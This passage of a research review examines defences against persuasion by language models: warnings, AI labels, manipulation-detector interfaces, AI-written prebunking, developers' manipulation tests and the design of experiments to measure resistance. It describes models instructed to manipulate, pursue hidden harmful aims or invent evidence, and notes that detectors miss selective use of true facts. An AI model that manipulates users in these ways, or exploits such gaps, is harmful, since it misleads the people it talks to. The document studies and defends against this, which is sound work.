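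The exact percentages are uncertain. Orchinik and Rand report an overall reduction of 48 per cent when they include the specific warning, but this is the average of the percentages for each topic. Dividing their average reduction (2.06 points) by the average change without a warning (8.42 points) gives only 24 per cent. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 estimate is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3).

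None of the three trials had a group that talked to a model about an unrelated subject. The percentages are therefore shares of the whole change between the first and second ratings, and persuasion may not have caused all of that change. People selected for a strong view tend to answer more moderately the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. If this tendency accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points in the economics trial, the strongest warning would have removed 34 per cent of the persuasive effect instead of 28. The percentages could also overstate the effect of the warnings, because someone who has just read that a machine will try to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded.

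Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject a good argument from a particular model. All the models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would also have resisted a balanced answer.

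In all three trials, people read the warning shortly before the conversation and gave their final opinion shortly after it. Nobody tested whether a warning still helps a week later, when the person opens a chatbot without a reminder.

### Does an AI label help?

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their label to test this approach. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Their statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

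Of the people who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Even without a label, at least 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Labels on written messages don't seem to help much either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some read it without a label. The message was about equally persuasive in each case. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes several studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. These findings are compatible if people rate an AI's argument poorly but still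 change their minds because of it.

Disclosing the instructions worked much better, but a campaign that wants to hide its aim could publish a misleading description. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audits. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid disclosure, because participants who saw the instructions found the methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

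In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK and found a similar reaction. Participants judged outreach more harshly when it was openly persuasive rather than informational, and when it came from an AI rather than a person. A campaign that disclosed both its intent to persuade and its use of AI could therefore lose trust even among people who never talked to its chatbot.

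### What existing lessons leave out

The prebunking videos described earlier do not prepare people for the way language models usually persuade. They teach people to spot tricks such as false dichotomies or, in the Instagram video by van der Linden and colleagues, emotional manipulation. The models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues were most persuasive when they supplied facts and evidence, so someone who had learned to spot every trick in the videos might find none of them in a model's argument.

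The mismatch is only partial. The information instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive in one experiment, so giving facts is not always a model's most persuasive strategy. A chatbot designed to sell something or keep a lonely user talking may rely on flattery and guilt, and a lesson on emotional manipulation could help people resist those tactics.

Issue-based inoculation has a different weakness, since refutation alone gave no protection against new arguments in McGuire's single-session experiment. Unlike a written attack, which contains a fixed set of arguments, a language model can keep producing new ones until one works.

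None of these trials tested a better lesson, so its content can only be inferred. The lesson would have to teach people that a list of true facts can mislead if they were all chosen to support one side. The weakened example could be a short exchange in which a model makes ten claims in favour of a policy. The refutation would point out which claims were wrong and what the model had left out, and show the same model arguing the opposite case just as fluently. For practice, people could ask a model for the best evidence against what it had just told them, and check one of its claims elsewhere. The lesson would also need examples of balanced answers, or people might learn to distrust any answer with many facts in it.

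In a related proposal, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience the ways AI fails, not just read about them, to resist them.

People can partly resist a fact-heavy model without a lesson on selective evidence. The model in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial argued with facts and evidence, and disclosing its instructions still halved its effect. But a warning about the source doesn't show people how to tell the model's false claims from its accurate ones. The lesson might help them do that, although most people might use only the warning.

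### Practice before the conversation

Two small trials come closer to a full inoculation by giving people examples or practice before they meet a manipulative model. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and pick the answers people would prefer. Like *Bad News*, the tutorial has people see manipulative messages and produce persuasive ones, in this case about losing weight.

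One group received a tutorial, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a model that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no good cause, or promoted certain hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (confidence interval 4 to 65 per cent, p = 0.045).

A 42 per cent reduction in the odds of giving in means a smaller percentage reduction in the number of people who give in. If half of the control group gave in, the odds would be 1 to 1. Lowering them to 0.58 to 1 would mean that 37 per cent gave in, about a quarter fewer people.

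People who had done the tutorial were also less likely to donate to the charity, so the tutorial may have made them more reluctant to give in general. Fan and colleagues point out that those who paid gave more to the charity than controls ($72 compared with $63) and less to the model without a cause ($43 compared with $61). They see this as evidence that people responded differently to good and bad requests. But the groups averaged fewer than 50 people, and only some of them paid, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

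The AI Watchdog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues also included two prebunking groups. Both read a briefing about the chatbot's five manipulative tactics, and one also had to write a manipulative message. The two groups followed 60.0 and 59.3 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent in the control group. Writing a message added almost nothing to the briefing's effect.

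Neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for both), so Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that only a warning during the conversation worked. But each group had just 30 people. Together, the two prebunking groups differ from the controls by 12 points, about three times the standard error. This rough calculation, made after seeing the results, suggests that the briefing probably helped.

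### Warnings during the conversation

People don't have to remember a lesson if a warning appears during the conversation. In AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog next to the chat barked when a separate language model detected a manipulative message, then named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. As described earlier, compliance fell to 53.7 per cent among people who could dismiss this prompt. The drop was especially clear for a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13 per cent of the people who received these warnings.

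Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the warnings to work best when people had to write a reply before continuing. People who had to reply followed 63.0 per cent of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate for the controls or for people who could dismiss the warning. The trial also can't show that warnings during the conversation are better than prebunking, because the gap between dismissible warnings and the briefing was 6 points, little more than its standard error.

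The detector also raised many false alarms. Each person read 28 messages from the chatbot, ten of which were meant to be manipulative. In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector flagged almost nine of those ten on average, but also about four of the other 18. Nearly a third of its warnings were about messages the researchers had meant to be harmless. Human coders found manipulation in only 2 per cent of such messages, so most of the warnings about them were probably mistakes. The main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people also began to reject good advice.

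*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings in a larger trial. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a model secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some of them, an interface called DISARM named the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, explained how they worked and disclosed the hidden aim. People with the interface shifted their beliefs 78 per cent less towards that aim than people without it. They also rated the advice as more biased and the model as less ethical and reliable.

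This is the largest reduction in any of these trials, but DISARM combines several kinds of help. It tells people about the model's aim, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, and teaches them about tactics, so the result doesn't show which part mattered. Because the model's aim was harmful, people also had a stronger reason to resist than they would with an ordinary political argument.

In interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype, Smith and colleagues found that users read short tags under the messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, which overwhelmed them. Users also paid less attention to the warnings when the manipulation was obvious. The researchers therefore removed the panel and made the model's manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

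Both interfaces check for manipulative tactics, so they have the same gap as the videos. A detector for flattery or appeals to guilt has no basis for flagging a calm list of accurate facts that all support one side. Catching that would require information about what the model left out.

### AI as a source of inoculation

Language models can also write and deliver inoculations, which makes it easier to prepare a new defence for every claim. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested this on 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote refutations of rumours about votes by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls. About nine in ten participants were assigned to a chatbot and the rest to a written article. Controls received AI-written material on other subjects, such as plans for voting. Everyone then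 read two real articles that promoted the rumours.

After the articles, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the treated group. The difference of 0.32 is larger than the whole effect of the attack, so the treatment, like the climate text described earlier, must have changed beliefs directly as well as protecting them.

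When 4,385 of the voters answered again one to three weeks later, after the election, the difference was 0.20. About 63 per cent of the initial effect remained, although this estimate is imprecise, and everyone had already rated the rumours right after the treatment, which may have helped to preserve the effect. Confidence that votes across the country would be counted correctly rose by 0.16 points at first, but the effect was no longer significant after the election. By then, the election result had changed Republicans' confidence far more than the treatment had.

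The treatment also reduced belief in rumours it had not mentioned, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 at the follow-up. Linegar and colleagues see this as broader resistance to misinformation. It could also mean the material reassured people about elections in general, especially since the chatbot could draw on general facts about election security. All the rumours were false, so the study didn't test whether people also became less willing to believe a true report of a problem.

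The chatbot reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the article did. The article group had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference, but there was no sign that a conversation was worth the extra resources. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a related experiment by the same team that used only articles and covered 4,293 voters and five rumours. After people read an article promoting a rumour, belief in it rose by 0.43 points among controls but fell slightly among those who had first read an AI-written refutation. A smaller effect remained after a week. Once experts had refined the instructions for the model, its articles worked about as well without further human review as with it.

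In a much smaller study, *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built and tested MindFort, a system whose chatbot argues against a true belief and guides the user towards a refutation. Each of the 61 people in the analysis completed four lessons on different subjects, such as dental hygiene and binge drinking. They talked to the chatbot in one lesson, read an essay supporting the belief in another, wrote their own refutations in a third, and had no preparation in the fourth. Each time, they then immediately read a misleading essay.

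On McGuire's 15-point scale, the essay lowered belief by 0.50 points when people had prepared with the chatbot, 1.62 when they had prepared by writing, 1.80 when they had prepared by reading, and 2.18 when they had not prepared. In a direct comparison, the chatbot was significantly better than no preparation. In a model that also accounted for differences between people and between topics, its advantage shrank to 0.32 points and was not significant.

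The averages also don't add up. Belief rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.50 after the attack, which should leave it 0.26 points below its starting level. Szabó and colleagues instead report a total fall of 1.35, probably because they removed outliers separately for each calculation. The supportive essay had the smallest total fall, at 0.54 points. MindFort may be a good way to make people practise, but these data don't show that it protects them better than simpler methods. The attack was a written text, as in the election experiments, so the study also doesn't test whether the practice would help against a model that can reply.

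## How should tests of AI persuasion measure resistance?

AI companies test how much their models can change people's views, but they don't prepare participants to resist persuasion. The three trials of warnings described earlier did, but they had no neutral conversation for comparison and did not compare accurate arguments with misleading ones. One experiment could prepare participants and include both comparisons. Under favourable assumptions, it would need just under 6,000 participants, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to compare AI with human persuaders.

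### What developers test now

OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its safety rules once and brought it back in a weaker form. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on particular risks, and the new version no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach and might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

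OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, brings persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks it covers. For the other three (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), OpenAI estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and defines three tiers of capability. It has no tiers for manipulation yet and calls its approach exploratory. It also thinks monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

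That view is reasonable for influence operations, because they need accounts that a company can watch for. But monitoring only shows OpenAI what people wrote. To find out how far a conversation changed their minds, someone has to measure their opinions and compare them with a control group's.

The same document is also OpenAI's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under which developers describe how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to measure something milder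 and then argue that it predicts such harm.

Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues work, tests models for manipulation. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm can reasonably be expected. A lower alert threshold gives the company warning before a model reaches that level. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic publication on measuring the persuasiveness of language models.

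For a model at the critical level, Google DeepMind recommends the lowest of its three grades of security against theft, partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". These defences presumably include warnings and prebunking, but nobody in Google's tests received either, so the company hasn't measured the resistance it is relying on.

### Google DeepMind's test

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of AI persuasion with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policies, investments and food supplements. Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for at least five turns with a model that argued for one side, while a control group turned over six cards whose arguments also favoured one side. Everyone then rated the belief again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus.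 Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on supplements, where it had no detectable advantage in getting people to act.

The cards are a poor control because they persuade people too. Comparing the model with them shows how much more persuasive it is than a one-sided text, not how much it persuades people overall. Akbulut and colleagues found that the cards were unusually effective in the health studies, which may partly explain why the model looked weak there. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using a neutral conversation as the control.

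Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the results as odds ratios, which are hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. The highest ratio for a change of belief is 3.6. If 5 per cent of people changed sides after reading the cards, then 16 per cent did so after talking to the model, 11 points more. If 20 per cent changed sides after reading the cards, then 47 per cent did so after talking to the model, 27 points more. The measure also counts a move from 49 to 51 as a change of sides, but not a move from 10 to 45. Google places the result below its alert threshold without giving the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

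The test is also too small to detect gradual improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK that found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor. At most 421 people talked to each model. If about half of them changed their beliefs, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

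In August 2026, Google DeepMind again reported a result below the threshold in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), but conceded that testing environments may not bring out everything a model can do. The choice of instructions alone can have this effect. As with GPT-5, the information instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in tests by Chen and colleagues, cutting its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A developer who tried only this instruction would have underestimated GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single attempt to draw out an ability as a lower bound on what the model can do.

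Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) warns that behaviour in the company's controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Google has also released the study materials, so other researchers could reuse them, correct the control group and add a defence.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Google also measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics, in both simulated conversations and records of real ones. In the simulations, one chatbot plays a user who has to make a decision and talks to the model being tested. Another model then counts tactics such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Simulating users is much cheaper than paying hundreds of participants.

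Akbulut and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the simulation is realistic. The model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation. The researchers also used 5,401 annotations by crowd workers to check the model that counts the tactics, but this only tests whether that model identifies tactics correctly, not whether simulated users react like people.

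Even a correct count of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to persuasion. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people, the share of its messages containing a tactic rose from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but on most measures the model did not change significantly more minds. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Like the warning systems described earlier, the count also misses the selective use of true facts.

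*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models comply with requests to argue for harmful causes. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on extreme topics. This is useful for judging a model's safeguards, but a model that complies may still be unconvincing.

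Simulated people would be even harder to validate for a test of resistance. Their opinions would have to shift about as much as real people's do, and inoculation would have to reduce that shift by as much as it does in real people. A language model given an inoculation text may show resistance only because the text suggests that it should. Researchers could check for this by running an experiment on people first and seeing whether simulated participants reproduce the average in every group. Without that check, simulations are still useful for finding faults in a model's instructions before the real experiment begins.

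### Six groups instead of two

In a better experiment, each person would first receive either an inoculation or a placebo, such as a lesson of the same length on an unrelated subject. They would then have a neutral conversation, a conversation with a model that argues from accurate claims, or one with a model that argues from misleading claims. Random assignment at both steps produces six groups. These are invented averages for attitudes after the conversation, on a scale where 100 means full agreement with the model's position:

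| | Neutral conversation | Accurate arguments | Misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Inoculation | 48.0 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

The persuasive effect in each row is the difference from the neutral conversation. The resistance effect compares the two rows:

resistance effect = 1 − (persuasive effect when inoculated ÷ persuasive effect when not)

For misleading arguments this is 1 − 9.3/12.9, or 28 per cent. For accurate arguments it is 1 − 11.1/12.9, or 14 per cent.

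The inoculation in this example also lowers agreement by 2 points when nobody tries to persuade anyone, much as the climate text changed beliefs directly. Without the neutral groups, researchers would compare 57.3 with 62.9 and conclude that the inoculation had removed 5.6 of the 12.9 points, or 43 per cent. The neutral groups also correct for people drifting towards the middle of the scale when they answer a second time.

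An inoculation should pass only if it reduces the persuasive effect of misleading arguments more than that of accurate ones. If it reduces both equally, it has made people harder to persuade of anything. Researchers need to test the difference between the two reductions directly. Finding a statistically significant reduction for misleading arguments but not for accurate ones isn't enough, because that can easily happen by chance when the true reductions are the same.

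### How many people would it take?

To compare two groups of equal size, each needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people. Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the spread of attitudes between individuals, after adjustment for their initial ratings. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. (For a 90 per cent chance, multiply n by 1.34.) A σ of 20 points is a plausible assumption. It corresponds to an unadjusted spread of about 33 points and a correlation of 0.8 between initial and final ratings.

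The strongest warning in the economics trial cut persuasion by 28 per cent, and the AI's immediate effect among people who later returned for the long follow-up was 12.9 points. A cut of that size would be 3.6 points, so n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 3.6², or about 480. Other comparisons need more:

| Comparison | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculated and uninoculated people after persuasion | 3.6 points | 480 |
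| The same, corrected with the neutral groups | 3.6 points | 960 |
| Misleading and accurate arguments, if inoculation weakens only the misleading ones | 3.6 points | 960 |
| The same, if it weakens accurate arguments half as much | 1.8 points | 3,850 |
| Inoculated and uninoculated people, once the persuasive effect has faded to 1.9 points | 0.5 points | 22,000 |

The number of people needed per group doubles from 480 to 960 because the corrected estimate combines four averages instead of two, and each has its own random error. In the favourable case, six groups of 960 make 5,760 people. The invented example above is less favourable because its inoculation also makes accurate arguments less persuasive, and detecting the 1.8-point difference would take about 23,000 people in total.

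Even then, the first experiment would be better at detecting an inoculation's effect than at measuring its size. With 960 people per group, a resistance effect of 28 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 45 per cent.

Researchers should therefore register the smallest effect that would matter before they run a test, as the team behind the YouTube trial did. If that effect were a 10 per cent reduction in persuasion, the corrected comparison would need about 7,500 people per group. Developers could likewise publish their alert thresholds before testing.

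### Making arguments accurate or misleading

As far as possible, the two persuasive conversations should differ only in the quality of their evidence. Both models should defend the same position, write a similar amount and make a similar number of claims. Otherwise, an inoculation that works against long messages might appear to work against false ones.

This is hard because persuasive models make some false claims without being told to, and telling one to invent information hardly raised the share of false claims in the 2025 test described earlier. Researchers could give each model a fixed set of claims that people have already checked, and verify in a pilot that it keeps to them. They would also need to record how often each model refuses to argue. No model refused in the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, but refusals on more harmful subjects could shrink the effect in one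 group and not in the other.

Akbulut and colleagues have already tested something close to these two conversations. In one condition they encouraged the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other they told it not to deceive people or invent information, although it also had a hidden aim and gave only one side of the argument. Adding an inoculation to both conditions would be a natural next step.

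One-sided selections of true facts may be the more realistic threat, and testing them on a separate pair of groups would add about 1,900 participants. To see whether the inoculation improves judgement, researchers could then ask people factual questions about what the claims left out, as well as their opinions.

### Topics and outcomes

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few topics. Suppose an inoculation reduces persuasion by 3.6 points on average, but the reduction varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2 points. An experiment on a single topic could easily find a reduction anywhere from zero to 7.5 points, however many people took part. With ten topics, the error from the choice of topics shrinks to about 1.2 points either way. Such variation is realistic. Across the ten policies that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged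 from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and the six headlines in the YouTube trial differed even more in relative terms.

Tests should include some topics that the inoculation used as examples and some new ones, to check whether the lesson transfers. Results from one country may not hold in another. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

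People who already agree with the model can't move much further toward its position. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). Tests should therefore have the model argue against each participant's initial view, as Chen and colleagues did in their second experiment.

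The experiment should measure behaviour as well as belief, since warned people may not admit that they were persuaded. The result can depend on which behaviour is measured. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model persuaded more people than the cards did to support a petition, but not detectably more to give up part of a bonus. The researchers also offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, so people the model had failed to persuade could not sign a petition for the position it argued for. Offering everyone the same petition, or the same charity, would make behaviour a more independent check on stated belief.

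### When to test, and what to record in ordinary use

In tests of a defence against persuasion, the most important delay is between the inoculation and the conversation with the AI. Researchers could assign separate groups to have the conversation a day, two weeks or two months after the inoculation, and test each group only once, because an early test can itself prolong the protection.

This approach also needs far fewer participants than a late follow-up, because researchers measure the persuasive effect while it is still large, however old the inoculation is. If the resistance effect had fallen from 28 to 14 per cent, comparing two persuaded groups would take about 1,900 people in each. If researchers waited until the persuasion itself had faded to 1.9 points, they would need 22,000 in each group. They would have to recruit about 32,000 per group if 31 per cent of people dropped out, as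 in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.

There is also an ethical reason to put the delay before the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues ended each session by telling participants what had really happened, in a video and a text followed by a compulsory quiz. To measure how long the effect of misleading arguments lasts, researchers would have to leave people misinformed for months, since correcting them would destroy the effect. With this order, they can correct everything right after the last question.

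Resistance is nearly impossible to measure in ordinary use. The eight-week trial of hidden arguments about basic income found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and cutting that effect by 28 per cent would change it by less than 0.01. Detecting that change would take more than 60,000 people per group, even with a good adjustment for initial opinions. A trial in ordinary use can measure exposure well, including how many people meet a persuasive conversation, how long it lasts and whether they saw the inoculation beforehand. The basic income trial similarly recorded who had encountered a mention of basic income.

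## What could prebunking do for a whole population?

Prebunking helps people only if they see it, learn something from it and still remember it when they meet something misleading. Its benefit to a population is therefore roughly

reach × effect × persistence − harm,

where harm means any loss of trust in sound information. Reach is the best-known factor, because platforms count it and charge for it. Field trials have measured the effect mainly as correct answers to a quiz question. They offer little reliable evidence on behaviour, and how long the effect lasts in ordinary use is still unclear. The harm may be close to zero, but even a very small loss of trust could outweigh the benefit.

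### What ten million impressions buy

Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 per thousand impressions for their Instagram video, so ten million impressions would cost $82,500. If each impression worked like a view in the YouTube trial, which raised correct answers by about 5 percentage points, 500,000 more people would answer a quiz question correctly.

That is far too optimistic, because an impression only means that the advertisement appeared on a screen. The campaign's 889,000 or so impressions reached 375,597 people, and 45,285 of them watched at least half of the video. At the same rates, ten million impressions would reach 4.2 million people, about 509,000 of whom would watch half:

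| Assumption | People who learn from it | Gain | Extra correct answers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every impression works like a YouTube view | 10 million | 5 points | 500,000 | $0.17 |
| Only people who watch half gain, as on YouTube | 509,000 | 5 points | 25,000 | $3.24 |
| The same people gain as much as on Instagram | 509,000 | 21 points | 109,000 | $0.76 |

The last row is probably too favourable, since the people who watched the Instagram video and answered the poll differed from the controls in other ways. YouTube is cheaper per viewer. Roozenbeek and colleagues paid about 5 cents for each 30-second view, while each view of half the shorter Instagram video cost 16 cents. Ten million YouTube views would cost $500,000 and produce about 500,000 extra correct answers, at $1 each.

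No trial has measured how many false beliefs these extra correct answers prevent. If one in ten meant that someone avoided a false belief, preventing each false belief would cost $10 on YouTube, and at one in a thousand it would cost $1,000. Both rates are guesses, and nothing in the field trials favours one over the other.

Repeating the ten million impressions every month would cost $990,000 a year. This might still leave people unprotected for most of each month, because an inoculation video had no measurable effect after 48 hours when viewers had not practised on a test right after watching it. Repeating the campaign every two days would cost about $15 million a year, and users would probably tire of it long before the year ended. A booster that explains the technique again may work better than repeating the same video, but nobody has tested one as an advertisement.

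### Who sees the advertisement?

*A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports that Google's prebunking campaigns reached most social media users in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Van der Linden told the journal *Science*, in a feature republished as Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024), that the videos reached more than half of Germany's population. But if only 12 per cent of those reached watch half of a video, as happened on Instagram, a campaign that reaches half of a country teaches about 6 per cent of it.

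Repeating the campaign might raise that share. If everyone had a 12 per cent chance of watching each time, nearly 80 per cent of people would watch at least once in twelve monthly campaigns. If the same people skipped the video every time, the share would stay at 12 per cent. The true figure must lie between the two, and a platform could work it out from its own records.

The same people are likely to keep skipping. Meta's system chooses whom to show an advertisement partly from their likes, website visits and app purchases, and favours those it predicts will respond. The video also affects how many people skip. In pilot tests of three versions, the share of plays that reached the halfway point ranged from 5 to 14 per cent.

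Some people notice an intervention and decide against it. Roozenbeek, Young and Madsen, in *The wilful rejection of psychological and behavioural interventions* (2025), argue that this depends on whether people think the problem is real, expect the intervention to work and trust whoever offers it. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to watch an inoculation video from Harvard University than one from the Russian government. But naming Harvard, the most trusted source, attracted no more interest than naming no source. In their simulations, people who saw no need for an intervention came to trust its source less, so an unwanted campaign could make the next one harder.

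Uneven reach matters more if misleading content is also unevenly spread. Suppose a tenth of people account for four fifths of all encounters with misleading posts, and are half as likely as everyone else to watch a prebunking video. If 12 per cent of the population watched the video, those viewers would account for less than 8 per cent of the encounters.

Age may be a poor way to choose an audience for prebunking against AI persuasion. Van der Linden and colleagues targeted people aged 18 to 34 because younger people seem more susceptible to misinformation. But Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age or politics and how much people changed their minds after talking to a language model. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

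### How much lost trust would cancel the benefit?

Making people more suspicious of news can do more harm than good when most news is reliable. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated this with a score that rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept misinformation. They assumed that 5 per cent of news is misinformation, and that people accept 60 per cent of reliable news and 30 per cent of misinformation.

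In the simulation, raising acceptance of reliable news from 60 to 61 per cent improved the score about as much as ending all acceptance of misinformation. This slightly overstates the relative value of accepting reliable news. By the formula for the score, ending acceptance of misinformation is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, while one more percentage point of acceptance of reliable news is worth 0.95. The two effects probably matched in the simulation because individual acceptance rates could vary above zero but not below it, so acceptance of misinformation still averaged about 8 per cent when it was meant to be zero. Acceptance of reliable news would actually have to rise by 1.6 percentage points to match the effect of ending acceptance of misinformation, which hardly changes the argument.

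The same reasoning gives a condition for prebunking. If a share p of what people read is misleading, and a campaign lowers acceptance of misleading items by g points and of sound items by h points, it improves the score only if

p × g > (1 − p) × h.

Suppose, generously, that the 5-point gain on YouTube meant a 5-point fall in acceptance of misleading news. If p, the share of news that is misleading, is 5 per cent, a 0.26-point fall in acceptance of sound news would cancel the benefit.

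Existing studies can't detect a loss that small. In the meta-analysis that analysed technique-based treatments separately, the confidence interval for their effect on trust in sound information ran from −0.08 to 0.17 standard deviations. For people who accept 60 per cent of sound news, that means between a fall of about 3 percentage points and a rise of about 6. The best estimate is a small rise, which would be a second benefit of prebunking, but the data are also consistent with a loss more than ten times the break-even.

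The score treats every item as equally important. Acerbi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a piece of reliable information could counter each piece of misinformation, so accepting the reliable information would be just as valuable as rejecting the misinformation. That holds only if people see both. The 5 per cent figure counts news from unreliable sources but leaves out group chats, memes, individuals' own posts and misleading stories from respectable newspapers. If p were 20 per cent, the break-even loss of trust would rise to 1.25 points. A campaign aimed at places where misleading content is common therefore has a much better chance of doing good than one aimed at everybody.

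### Could protected people shield others?

Vaccination protects even the unvaccinated once enough people are immune. Whether prebunking can do the same is the "ultimate question", according to CREST. *IPSR Model* (2025) explores this with equations from epidemiology. It divides a population into people who have not heard a piece of misinformation, people who have been prebunked, people who spread it and people who have stopped. In the model, prebunking a larger share of the population at the start greatly reduces the number of spreaders, but forgetting makes people vulnerable again.

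Herd immunity to a rumour would be hard to achieve. Suppose each person who shares a rumour leads 1.2 others to share it. For the rumour to die out, that number has to fall below 1, a reduction of more than a sixth. If 12 per cent of people, spread evenly through the population, have watched a prebunking video, the rumour would keep spreading even if none of them ever shared it. At 1.05 new sharers each, the rumour would die out if the same 12 per cent became about 40 per cent less likely to share it. None of the field trials has shown a reliable reduction in sharing.

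Better targeting could help. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) treats the choice of whom to prebunk as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to stop as much spread as possible by messaging a limited number of people. It also recommends delivering the message just before people are likely to meet misinformation, which would give the effect less time to fade. Only a platform could do this well, because it requires knowing who is connected to whom and what they are about to see.

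### Limits on the models

A limit on a language model applies to everyone who talks to it, whether or not they have watched a prebunking video. The best evidence on such limits comes from four experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the one that required accurate claims.

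These are the changes in belief, in points:

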